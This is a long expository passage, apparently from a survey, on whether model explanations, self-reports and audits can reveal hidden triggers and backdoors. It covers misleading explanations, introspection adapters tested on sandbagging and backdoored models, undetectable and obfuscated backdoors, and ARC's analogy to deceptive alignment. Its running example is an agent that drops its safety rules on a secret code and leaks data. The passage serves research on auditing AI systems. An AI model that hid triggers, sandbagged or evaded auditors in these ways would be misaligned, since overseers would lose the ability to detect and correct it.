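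For example, a model reads a description of a patient, judges whether the patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the description and the answer. It then predicts the first model's judgement of another patient from the same dataset, who differs in at most two features. It makes this prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

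normalised gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70 to 80 per cent, the gain is 10 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 33 per cent. A perfect explanation scores 100 per cent, a useless one scores zero, and a misleading one can score below zero.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped, correcting between 11 and 37 per cent of the predictors' mistakes. The conclusion also held when the researchers used the models' written reasoning instead of the explanations meant for users. A perfect score was impossible because models sometimes answer the same question differently. For one model that scored 36 per cent, this randomness limited the highest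 possible score to 78 per cent.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if the model's real reasons were different. To test this, the researchers swapped in explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that models have some information about their own criteria that other models lack. However, the other models' explanations produced about nine-tenths of the improvement in prediction, so most of it doesn't depend on that information.

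Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. This happened in about 7 per cent of cases for frontier models and about 15 per cent for the smallest model.

In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove straight on and explained that it was following a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved and killed the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. The first explanation gives a reader no reason to suspect that the stated principle has an exception that depends on gender. Such cases were not typical. For example, in predictions of income, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. The researchers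 conclude that models mostly struggle to put their criteria into words and are not trying to hide social bias.

### Would a high score reveal a rare condition?

An explanation can score fairly well and still omit the behaviour that matters. Suppose the example agent has refused a harmful request from an unauthorised user, and a predictor must say what the agent will do in the other three combinations of request and user. If the predictor guesses at random, its accuracy is 50 per cent. Given the explanation "I refused because the request was harmful", it gets both harmless cases right but wrongly predicts that the agent will refuse a harmful request from an authorised user. Its accuracy is now 67 per cent, a gain of 33 per cent. This is close to the best score that Mayne and colleagues measured, even though the explanation completely hides the exception for authorised users. The score is higher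 still if authorised users seldom send harmful requests.

The trigger would hardly ever come up, because the cases in each pair differ in at most two features, while a random code differs from k in ten bits on average. Only 211 codes lie within two bits of k, counting k itself, so about one request in 5,000 could be paired with k. The leak might not come up at all, because Mayne and colleagues take their cases from existing data, which may include no case with both safeguards off.

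The normalisation gives a rare trigger its full weight if the score is measured over every code. A predictor who assumes that no code matters is wrong about one code in 1,048,576. An explanation that names k corrects that error and scores 100 per cent, while one that omits k scores zero. But if the sample doesn't include k, the predictor is always right without any explanation, and the formula divides zero by zero.

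Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes the average case and may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. They also leave open whether explanations stay faithful when a model has a reason to hide something.

A test of whether rationales reveal rare conditions would need models with planted behaviours, so that the researchers know each condition. It could work as follows:

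1. The model makes a decision on an ordinary input, gives its reason and states what would have changed the decision.
2. A predictor sees two new inputs that differ only in the planted condition, and predicts the model's action on each, once with the rationale and once without it.
3. The researchers score only pairs on which the model's action really changes, and report the worst result for any condition alongside the average.
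4. They repeat the test on a model without the planted behaviour, to see how often rationales warn of conditions that don't exist.

To test the agent's trigger, one input would contain k and the other a wrong code. A predictor who knows only that the agent refused "because the request was harmful" would wrongly predict that it refuses both, even if that reason worked well for predicting its responses to ordinary requests. The test should also include models trained to give false reasons, because success with cooperative models might not extend to them.

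Such a test would show how far to trust rationales in general. An auditor couldn't run it on a model with an unknown trigger, because she wouldn't know which pairs of inputs to build. She could still ask the model to describe its overall behaviour instead of explaining individual decisions.

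## Can a written description of a whole policy name a hidden trigger?

An explanation of one decision can leave out every condition that didn't apply, but a description of the whole policy can include them. To describe the example agent's trigger, someone only has to write "I drop all my rules if the code is" followed by the 20 digits of k.

A description can still omit the trigger. Its wording may allow exceptions, or its writer may not know the trigger or may not report it.

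### Sentences that stay true despite exceptions

"The agent refuses harmful requests" is what linguists call a generic, a general statement without a word such as "all" or "most". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations*, a generic carries no information about how many members of a group have the property. "Ravens are black" is true despite a few albino ravens, and "ducks lay eggs" is true although only mature females do. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" counts as true although only about 1 per cent do. Yet people reject "humans are right-handed", even though more than 90 per cent are. In one family of theories, a generic means that enough individuals have the property, but Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, points out that it is hard to specify how many are enough.

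So a describer can truthfully write "the agent refuses harmful requests" despite the exception for authorised users and the trigger. The tick example suggests that people might also accept "the agent leaks data" as true of an agent that rarely does so. An auditor can't learn from either sentence how often or when the behaviour occurs.

*Difference is resource, not failure* takes a stricter view of the stock example "birds fly". It argues that, because of the nature of the exceptions, the statement needs qualification where truth is at stake, even though only about 60 of nearly 10,000 species are flightless. An auditor can avoid this dispute by asking for a sentence with "every" in it. "The agent refuses every harmful request" is false if there are any exceptions, so an honest and well-informed describer would have to add them.

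The list of exceptions may be long. Suppose 1,000 unrelated codes made the agent drop its rules. There are about 2 to the power of 11,470 ways to choose 1,000 codes, so no system of abbreviation can describe most of these sets in fewer than about 11,470 bits, or about 2,400 letters and spaces. If the set of codes could be any size, a typical description would take about 220,000 characters. Other languages face the same limit because it comes from the number of possible policies. A description may also be long if the network responds to a condition that people have no word for, as in Hewitt and colleagues' example of AlphaGo's move 37.

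### Recognising a trigger without being able to state it

The model itself is the obvious candidate to write the description. In 2025, Betley and colleagues studied what language models can say about behaviours they learned through fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. As Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Introspection Adapters*, the models could sometimes describe what they had learned, but not reliably.

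Backdoors are harder to describe. A model could correctly answer whether it has a backdoor but fail to state the trigger, because the first takes only a yes or a no, while the agent's trigger takes 20 correct bits. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *From Poisoned to Aware* that Betley and colleagues found that even advanced models could not state their triggers. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that a trigger leads to misbehaviour often can't work backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger.

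Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, measured the gap between describing a behaviour and naming its trigger. They made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each brought up its own topic, such as basketball, only if the user's message began with a "SEP code" that started with the right three digits. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering its original weights. With the adapter attached, 4,660 of the versions learned to answer the question "What topic were you trained on?" correctly. They kept the other 100 for testing.

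A language model rated how close each answer came to the true topic, on a scale from 1 to 5. One model with 4 billion parameters averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The researchers then trained a new adapter to name the three digits instead. It failed on all 100 test versions for each of five models. By the 3/n rule, 500 failures mean the true success rate is probably below 0.6 per cent, and random guessing would achieve 0.1 per cent. An auditor who knew the format could have tried all 1,000 codes.

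Goel and colleagues compare the trigger to a hash, a scrambled version of a text that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A website that stores only the hash of a password can recognise the password but can't print it. Similarly, a model may be able to describe its hidden behaviour just by setting it off, but it would have to run its own detector backwards to name the trigger. The researchers call this partly speculation, and an ordinary network's detector may be much easier to reverse than a hash. But the comparison shows how a model could be honest and still unable to write down its trigger.

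### Letting the model test its guesses

One remedy for the reversal curse is to add reversed copies of the training examples, so that the model also learns to produce the question from the answer. Betley and colleagues found that this worked on large models. As Shen and colleagues describe the test, the model was given a bad response and wrote a prompt that might have caused it. The prompt counted as correct if the trigger appeared anywhere in it.

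Shen and colleagues used a stricter score on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They scored each guess by dividing its overlap with the true trigger by everything that appears in either, so naming half a trigger and nothing else earns about half a point. Both models scored zero without reversed examples, and with them the best of 200 guesses averaged only 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for the other.

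They then added reinforcement learning:

1. A prompt explains what a backdoor is, describes the misbehaviour and asks the model to propose a trigger.
2. Software adds the proposed trigger to ten requests and records the share E on which the misbehaviour occurs.
3. The proposal earns a reward of (E + E × S)/2, where S is higher for shorter triggers.
4. Training makes proposals with high rewards more likely, and the software brings back the best earlier ones.

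One model had learned to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO". Its first guess at the trigger was "fake weight loss drug", which scored 0.09. It later guessed "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string, which scored 0.833, and finally "SUDO" alone, which scored 0.975. Across five backdoors, the best of five guesses now scored between 0.54 and 1.00. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters, of which the model's guess included five. Five were enough to set off the behaviour, so the guess would still help an auditor.

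So models can learn to name the condition, but in this study the prompt supplied the behaviour. The researchers also had the training data and reversed all of it, which an outside auditor might not be able to do. The method also requires the model to name the trigger correctly at least occasionally, so that training has a correct answer to reward. On the example agent, a guess with 19 correct bits would earn nothing, so the model would have to produce all of k before training could reinforce the answer.

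### One adapter for many models

Goel and colleagues' topic adapter worked poorly outside the task it was trained for. When they applied it to models fine-tuned on news stories, it scored only 1.25 out of 5 at identifying the headline. Shenoy and colleagues therefore trained what they call an introspection adapter on much more varied behaviours, mostly using a larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

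They start from a base model M and fine-tune many copies of it, each with a known behaviour. Altogether they built 682 such models in eight categories, including backdoors, odd habits, harmful role-play and sandbagging, though their main tests used adapters trained on six or seven of the categories. For copy i, let Δᵢ be the change that fine-tuning made. The researchers write descriptions of the behaviour, such as "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead". They then train a single adapter A on all the copies together, to minimise

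loss(A) = −average of log P(description of behaviour i, given a general question), computed by M + Δᵢ + A

Only A changes during this training. The same A has to work for every copy, so it can't memorise one answer and has to make each model report something about its own Δᵢ. In a second stage, the researchers collect reports on held-back models, and a judge scores each report from 1 to 10. Further training then favours the more accurate reports.

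The main test used 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to disclose them. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of them. It seems to draw out information already in the models, since even a very small adapter improved the descriptions considerably.

The judge was told to accept a report that identified the right kind of behaviour even if the details differed. For example, "I sandbag on math problems" counted as correct for a model that sandbags on number theory. By that standard, "I sometimes ignore my rules" would probably count as a correct description of the example agent's trigger. On the 1-to-10 scale, the same maths answer scored 7, the minimum for a preferred answer in the second stage. Training could therefore reward a report that leaves out part of the condition, although the full description was also among the preferred answers.

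#### Reports that miss the condition

Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher but behave normally in plain text. They asked each model many questions, and a second language model condensed the answers into five guesses. At least one guess matched the behaviour in 57.8 per cent of runs, and this happened at least once for seven of the nine models. But the adapter never mentioned the cipher. The researchers find this unsurprising, because the ciphers' names had appeared only in users' messages, which the models did not learn to write.

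In one successful run, the correct guess among five was that the model complies uncritically with requests. Another guess, that it downplays medical emergencies, was a common false report. An auditor who tested the correct guess with harmful requests in plain text would see the model refuse them, and might discard that guess along with the false one. A description that names the behaviour but not the condition that triggers it can therefore look wrong when tested.

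On two sandbagging models from a UK government auditing exercise, the adapter usually gave the wrong condition. It typically reported that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly unless the user included a password. This description resembles the adapter's training examples more than the models' actual behaviour. The researchers therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance. Such claims made up 33.0 per cent of responses from the two sandbagging models and 15.8 per cent from comparable models that do not sandbag.

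That difference is weak evidence about any single report. If one model in 100 sandbags, a single claim of sandbagging raises the probability from 1 per cent to only about 2 per cent. Asking more questions gives a better estimate of how often a model makes the claim, but that rate may differ between models for reasons unrelated to sandbagging. The researchers had no harmless model of the same size to compare with. They also report that the adapter tends to falsely attribute behaviours from its training set to the model it describes, especially when applied to the base model.

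A different model had learned habits that exploit the scoring system used in its training. With the adapter, the model described 16 of 52 habits, compared with two without it, but it never stated the aim that connected them. Knowing that aim might help an auditor predict what the model will do in a new situation, while a list of separate habits gives little help.

The adapter also works less well on behaviour that predates its training. In a test of two behaviours, correct reports fell from 22 to 8 per cent for one and from 26 to 10 per cent for the other when the base model already had the behaviour. This matters to an auditor whose only available base model may already contain the backdoor.

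### From 1.00 to 0.00 with the same adapter method

In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński applied an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of a 14-billion-parameter model, seven with a hidden behaviour and one control. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a success if any of the five answers described the behaviour. This measure is generous, because a model that describes the behaviour in one answer out of eight succeeds on about half the questions.

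| Hidden behaviour | When it appears | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Puts French phrases into English replies | The prompt contains some French | 1.00 |
| Writes replies as a computer terminal session | The prompt contains a personal aside in brackets | 1.00 |
| Gives harmful advice | The conversation concerns fish or the sea | 0.37 |
| Brings up German nationalism and imperial history | No fixed trigger; training only matched numbers to former German cities | 0.33 |
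| Gives false answers | The model receives a particular system prompt | 0.08 |
| Phrases replies as requests for cooperation | The user asks for a word count | Near 0 |
| Answers entirely in French | The prompt contains a rare marker | 0.00 |

For the last two behaviours, at least 99 per cent of the adapter's answers confidently described some other behaviour.

The fine-tuning method explains part of this. When Kutsyk and Zieliński changed the settings used to train a model to insert French phrases, the adapter's success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.10. The new settings also left the model's last ten layers untrained, but the rate was still only 0.04 when they trained those layers too. They conclude that the size and strength of the fine-tuning update mattered instead. This doesn't explain why the adapter failed on answering entirely in French, where the rate was at most 0.13 with either set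 of settings. On three other behaviours, neither set was consistently better. An auditor therefore can't reliably predict whether the adapter will work on a new model.

Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. They run the model on up to 500 of these examples and on equally many neutral prompts, then subtract the average activations on the neutral prompts from the average on the examples. This difference gives a direction, as in the simplest linear probes. They train the adapter to keep the model's activations close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. A further penalty keeps the answers in ordinary English, because otherwise the model may perform the behaviour instead of describing it, for instance by replying in French.

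This method averaged 0.66 over the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and never fell below 0.10. The share of answers that described a wrong behaviour fell from 59 to 29 per cent. The reports also seem to reflect what the model has learned, not just what its data contains. As one model was trained to answer in French, the success rate was at most 0.08 while the backdoor was weak and rose above 0.50 once it was strong.

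But both methods often added a false condition, such as "when the user greets me in Spanish", and the report still counted as correct because the judge again scored only the behaviour. An auditor with the fine-tuning data could find the real condition more easily by reading that data, since 30 per cent of the examples for that backdoor began with the marker.

The reports are more useful for behaviour that isn't obvious from the data. One model learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions and then began giving false answers more generally. The judge classified 420 of its 500 reports as describing this broader tendency, compared with none from the introspection adapter. The count of 420 is probably much too high, because human raters agreed with only about 30 per cent of the judge's "broad" labels across the models they checked.

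### Changes that nobody planted

In all these studies, the researchers chose what each model would learn, although a few behaviours spread beyond the training examples. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026) studied the side effects of fine-tuning in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for various purposes. They gave these and the original models 1,523 prompts in 13 safety categories, and a judge rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with a harmful request. The change in a category is the fine-tuned model's average rating minus the original's.

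The researchers trained adapters to report these changes as safer, riskier or largely unchanged. Their own adapter design processes the original model's computation and the change from fine-tuning separately, instead of adding them together. On new models and familiar categories, it gave the right direction 72.6 per cent of the time for models based on Qwen and 60.6 per cent for those based on Gemma. Always giving the most common answer from the training data would have scored 64.6 and 53.7 per cent. When the categories were also new, the adapter scored 56.3 and 51.9 per cent, compared with 48.4 and 51.0 for the most common answer. These results suggest that the adapter learned something, but its gain for Gemma on new categories was only 0.9 points.

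These reports describe a change in behaviour and need to include only the condition given in the question. If an auditor asks how a model's safety has changed for cyberattacks, the answer can be "slightly riskier" without identifying which cyberattack requests the model now accepts.

The adapters can also write longer reports. For each model and category, a language model compared the old and new answers and wrote ten reference reports of 200 to 300 words. Another language model scored the adapter's report from 1 to 5 for coverage and for precision, giving most weight to tendencies that recurred across the ten. Longer reports can earn partial credit for details that a one-word label leaves out, and adapters improved the scores in every setting. However, the model that wrote the reference reports was instructed to treat an isolated case as an exception, not a trend, unless it revealed a clear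 and important change in a safety boundary. A report could therefore score well without mentioning a rare behaviour.

The short labels hide rare behaviour more completely. A change of less than 0.08 in the average rating counts as "largely unchanged". The category for cyberattacks has 257 prompts, so a model that went from full refusal to full compliance on one of them would raise the average by 4/257, or about 0.016. The correct label would become "slightly riskier" only if the model did this on at least six prompts. If the model complied only when a prompt contained a secret code, and none of the 257 prompts did, the average would not change, and an adapter trained on these labels would learn to answer "largely unchanged".

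## Does a more expressive language remove the blind spots?

Many omissions come from limits on what a language can express, or express briefly. A decision tree needs 1,048,576 leaves to tell whether the number of ones among 20 bits is odd, and a set of Horn rules can omit the fact that the example agent leaks whenever both safeguards are off. An obvious remedy is a language without these limits.

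Boolean circuits are one such language. A circuit passes true-or-false inputs through AND, OR and NOT gates to produce an output. Circuits can represent any policy over true-or-false features, often compactly. The odd-number check takes 19 exclusive-or operations, each made of a few gates, and checking whether two 10-bit fields match takes ten comparisons.

Neural networks are as expressive as Boolean circuits. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, prove that a computer can quickly convert any Boolean circuit into an equivalent network. An auditor who has a model's weights therefore has a complete and exact description of its policy in a very expressive language, but she still has to find the dangerous behaviour in it.

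### Questions that are easy for trees and hard for networks

Barceló and colleagues compare kinds of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about their decisions. In one of their examples, a journal's software rejects a paper. The author might ask for the smallest change that would get it accepted, or which of its features were enough to get it rejected regardless of the others. The table shows how hard such questions are to answer for three kinds of model.

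| Question | Decision tree | Weighted sum with a threshold | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that alters the decision? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do these features settle the decision by themselves? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

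"Fast" means the running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model. For the other entries, no known algorithm is fast on every model. Most computer scientists think Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones, and #P-complete problems are harder still.

Answering the first question could expose the agent's trigger. Suppose the auditor has an exact tree for the trigger and a request with a wrong code. An algorithm works up from the leaves, recording at each node the fewest features she would have to change to get a different action. At the root, it finds the smallest change that makes the agent drop its rules, and that change gives her k.

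With a network, it can be hard even to find out whether the agent ever leaks, because a network can simulate any circuit, and deciding whether a circuit ever outputs "yes" is NP-complete.

Trees are easier to question than weighted sums in one row of the table and harder in another, so neither is easier overall. Exact counting is hard for weighted sums, but a fast algorithm can approximate the count to any desired accuracy. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can do this for networks.

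Combining simple models can also make questions about them harder to answer. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) examines five types of question about ensembles of decision trees. Four can be answered in polynomial time for any fixed number of trees, but the exponent may grow with that number. An auditor might therefore be able to answer these questions for an ensemble of three trees but not for one of 300.

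The results in the table describe the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, so they show only that an auditor can't count on these questions being easy to answer. The questions may be much easier to answer for her network than for the hardest network of its size, and software often solves NP-complete problems in practice.

### Restricting the questions

An auditor can also choose the language of her questions. *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues, 2023) starts from an existing query language, FOIL. One of FOIL's two basic relations holds when the model outputs "yes" for a complete input, and the other holds when one partial description of an input is contained in another. Users combine these with "and", "or", "not", "for every" and "there is".

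FOIL can't express the question in the table's third row because it can't compare the sizes of two sets of features, but it can express other questions about decision trees that are probably too hard to answer even with a polynomial number of calls to a solver for NP problems.

Arenas and colleagues therefore added a relation that compares how many features two descriptions specify, and restricted "for every" and "there is" to the nodes and leaves of the tree. A computer can check all 999 nodes of a tree with 500 leaves, but not all 3⁷⁸⁴ partial descriptions of an input with 784 true-or-false features.

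The resulting language, DT-FOIL, can express only questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, it still can't express a query for the smallest set of features that settles a decision. Adding an operation that finds the best description meeting a DT-FOIL condition makes such queries possible. This operation needs a polynomial number of calls to a solver.

Their program doesn't cover the whole extended language, but it answers every type of question in the paper. It takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes and hundreds of features. In one test on images of handwritten digits, it found that adding a single white pixel to a picture of a 3 changed the answer of a 500-leaf tree, which few people would have noticed by reading the leaves.

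### Is this model altered?

In the cases so far, nobody was trying to make the answers hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan model. The company wants to sell customers a small change to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

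The first method uses digital signatures. The company creates signatures with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check whether a signature is valid. The company adds this check to the model, which treats part of an application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan.

An auditor who can only query the model can't efficiently tell it from an honest one. If she can read the code, she may find the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. She could then describe the trigger briefly and exactly by saying that the model approves any application with a valid signature under this public key. But she still couldn't efficiently produce such an application, because that would mean forging a signature. By contrast, a circuit that openly compares a request's code with k reveals k.

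Their second method hides the alteration even from an auditor who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights that training never changes. The company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data, but draws those random weights so that they contain a secret pattern. To distinguish them from ordinary random numbers, the auditor would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider intractable.

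The company activates this second backdoor by adding the same secret to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the secret. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) also reports that an attacker without the secret can efficiently find inputs that fool the network even better. The company therefore gains no real advantage from the alteration, even though it is undetectable.

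The auditor may be able to remove the effect of an alteration without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that she can average the model's answers over slightly perturbed copies of each input, which cancels the effect of small secret changes. This works only if she knows roughly how large the changes can be. If she perturbs the inputs too much, the model becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs.

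### Is this input a trigger?

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask a different question. Instead of deciding whether a model has a backdoor, their defender has to decide whether a particular input activates one. With the signature backdoor this is easy for anyone who has found the check, because she can run it on the input. They study the general case as a game:

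1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original policy f from some class of policies.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered policy f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, with equal probability, and has to say which.

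The defender has a complete description of the policy and can win half the time by guessing.

#### Why the trigger must be random

Suppose each policy in the class drops all its rules for exactly one 20-bit code. If the attacker could see x* before choosing f, she could choose an f that reacts to x* and an f* that reacts to some other random code. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a policy with one secret code and an input that doesn't contain it, so he could do no better than guess.

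In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. The random trigger is then almost certainly a code that f ignores, so f* has to react to it. The defender can check whether the policy he received drops its rules on the input he received, and he loses only about one game in a million.

#### The best possible defence

For a defender with unlimited computing power, Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest achievable probability of winning is

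max(½, 1 − Θ(VC · ε))

Here Θ means "up to a constant factor", and VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the class. This dimension is the largest number d for which policies in the class can produce all 2ᵈ combinations of yes and no on some set of d inputs. For the policies with one secret code, d is 1, because no policy outputs yes for two codes. For the class of all policies on 20 bits, d is 1,048,576.

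The proof shows that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee a probability above the larger of ½ and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. If d is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5 and 99.95 per cent of the time.

The defender's winning strategy relies on surrogates' tendency to miss rare triggers. The defender trains several surrogates, each on a fresh, small random sample of the policy's answers, and takes a majority vote of their predictions. Most of the surrogates never see a rare trigger in training, so they predict what the original policy would have done. If the vote disagrees with the policy on the input the defender has received, the defender classifies that input as a trigger.

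Each sample must be large enough to learn from, which takes more examples as d grows. It must also be small enough to miss the inputs that the attacker changed, so it can't be much larger than 1/ε. Both are possible only if ε is small compared with 1/d. Otherwise, the attacker can use inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Changing the answer to one of them produces another member of the class, so the defender has no evidence of the change.

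Christiano and Hilton wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. If the VC dimension were one billion, the attacker could reduce any defender to guessing once ε reached about one in a billion.

### A tree gives its trigger away

The voting strategy can take exponential time, but for small decision trees there is a much faster one. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and no tree in the class has more than s leaves. To win with probability at least 1 − δ, the defender follows the input to its leaf, counts the features tested on the way, and calls the input a trigger if

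2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s

This takes about as long as running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues prove that it works whenever ε is below δ²/s²:

1. On x*, the original tree reaches a leaf at depth D and the altered tree reaches one at depth D*. At least a share 2^(−D−D*) of all inputs reach both of these leaves.
2. The two trees disagree on all those inputs, because each leaf has a single answer. The share is therefore at most ε, so at least one of the leaves must be deep enough to raise the alarm.
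3. That leaf is unlikely to be in the original tree. It has at most s leaves, and each leaf deep enough to raise the alarm contains at most a share δ/s of the inputs. A random trigger therefore reaches one of them with probability at most δ.

The agent's trigger fits in a tree with 21 leaves. With δ at 5 per cent, the alarm goes off for any request that reaches depth 9 or more. A request with the right code reaches depth 20, so it sets off the alarm, but so does any request with a wrong code whose first eight bits are correct. About one random request in 256 has such a code.

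An auditor has to apply this test to the model's own tree or an exact copy, because a distilled tree that has lost the trigger sends k to the same shallow leaf as every other code. The test also depends on all inputs being equally likely. If they aren't, most ordinary requests might reach a deep leaf.

### A circuit can keep it hidden

For circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of inputs, Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. They assume, as most cryptographers do, that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. Such obfuscation scrambles circuits so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two circuits of the same size and behaviour a scrambled version came from.

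One-way functions make it possible to build a pseudorandom function whose key someone can "puncture" at a chosen input. The punctured key computes the function everywhere else, but the value at that input looks random to anyone who has only this key. The proof compares three scrambled circuits:

- **The original** computes the pseudorandom function with its full key.
- **The intermediate circuit** uses a key punctured at x* and stores the correct answer for x* separately.
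- **The altered circuit** is the same as the intermediate one, except that it stores the wrong answer for x*.

The first two circuits behave identically, so the scrambling makes them indistinguishable. The last two differ in one stored bit, but the correct value of that bit looks random to anyone with only the punctured key. The defender therefore can't efficiently tell the original circuit from the altered one, even with the complete circuit and the trigger.

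A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because the two circuits differ on only one input and the VC dimension of the class is polynomial. So the circuit contains the information he needs, but he has no efficient way to extract it. For Haralambiev's conjecture about probes to hold, a neural network's workings would have to be about as well hidden as the information in this circuit.

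Expressiveness alone doesn't cause the problem. Christiano and colleagues also describe a class of policies that behave so irregularly that no efficient algorithm can learn them. Each policy's description lists its one special case separately, so the defender only has to check whether his input is that case.

For Boolean formulas, a restricted form of circuit, nobody knows whether an efficient defence exists. Adapting the test for trees to look for gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs fails on a formula that Thomas Read found. The original policy takes 21 bits and outputs yes when the last two are both 1. The altered policy also outputs yes when the first 20 bits are 1 and the last is 0, which happens about once in two million random inputs. Read wrote the altered formula so that every gate receives each possible combination of its inputs at least one time in eight.

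Rewriting his formula as "either the first 20 bits are all 1, or the last two are" keeps the policy the same but makes the change easy to spot. The first part is the trigger, which is true for only about one random input in a million.

### Would ordinary training hide anything this well?

Training a model on data is very different from deliberately scrambling a circuit, and Christiano and colleagues agree that their construction is unlikely to arise from ordinary training.

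Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this objection for attackers who plant a trigger only through the labels of the training data. If training on those labels installs the trigger condition, then the training procedure is an algorithm that learns the condition from examples. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the condition. An attacker therefore can't use this method to install a condition that is too hard to learn.

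Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the theorem. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rose together. When recovering the trigger condition would have required solving a hard cryptographic problem, neither did better than chance.

However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger. For the agent's code, any positive example contains k, so an auditor who had one would have little need for the theorem. The theorem is more useful for conditions that many different inputs satisfy, such as a style of writing, because someone who has caught a few attacks can learn to recognise new ones. Kaneko also does not cover how to detect that a backdoor exists, or attackers who set the weights or the random numbers directly.

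ARC answers the objection by saying that most trained networks are already largely obfuscated to the people trying to understand them. This is true but weaker than the theorem about circuits, because people may fail to understand a network that an efficient algorithm could still analyse.

Bogdanov and colleagues study a type of deep network whose first layer compresses the input using fixed random weights and whose later layers roughly preserve distances. They prove that such a network contains pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs, and that nobody can find these pairs efficiently under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is true even if the network's developer is honest. They conclude that natural networks can "inherently possess cryptographic properties".

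A dishonest developer can choose the first layer so that they know a secret change that can be made to any input while barely affecting the output. Even with all the weights and unlimited computing power, an auditor could hardly tell this network from an honest one. The developer could use the secret to get a harmful input past a filter, for example. But the hidden property is a failure to distinguish two inputs, not a rule for misbehaving. Developers of large language models also normally train the first layer instead of leaving it random.

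Conditional defection raises a further difficulty, because its trigger isn't random. ARC studies backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can behave differently later. ARC warns that the voting strategy may fail here, because new models trained in a similar way may also be deceptive. Suppose the example agent's defender takes all samples from a laboratory that keeps its logging on. The copies are then trained on no cases in which both safeguards are off. If they generalise as the agent did, they will also leak, and the vote will not detect the problem.

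Christiano and colleagues have more hope for methods that examine how a model computes its answer, as the leaf-depth test does. A defender might spot the part of a model that infers it is no longer in training, and may also have records of the training process. In their circuit construction, a defender with the original unpunctured key could easily detect the trigger by computing the correct answer for the input and comparing it with the circuit's.

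## How can an auditor find what a summary has left out?

Researchers can measure what an audit misses by planting a known rule in a model and checking how much of it the auditor recovers. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this with 720 small language models, each fine-tuned to follow its own randomly drawn decision tree. The models give yes-or-no answers to cases described by ten fields. In one set of cases, about violating a safety policy, the fields include the user's authorisation, the level of oversight and whether logging is on, so some planted rules could closely resemble the example agent's.

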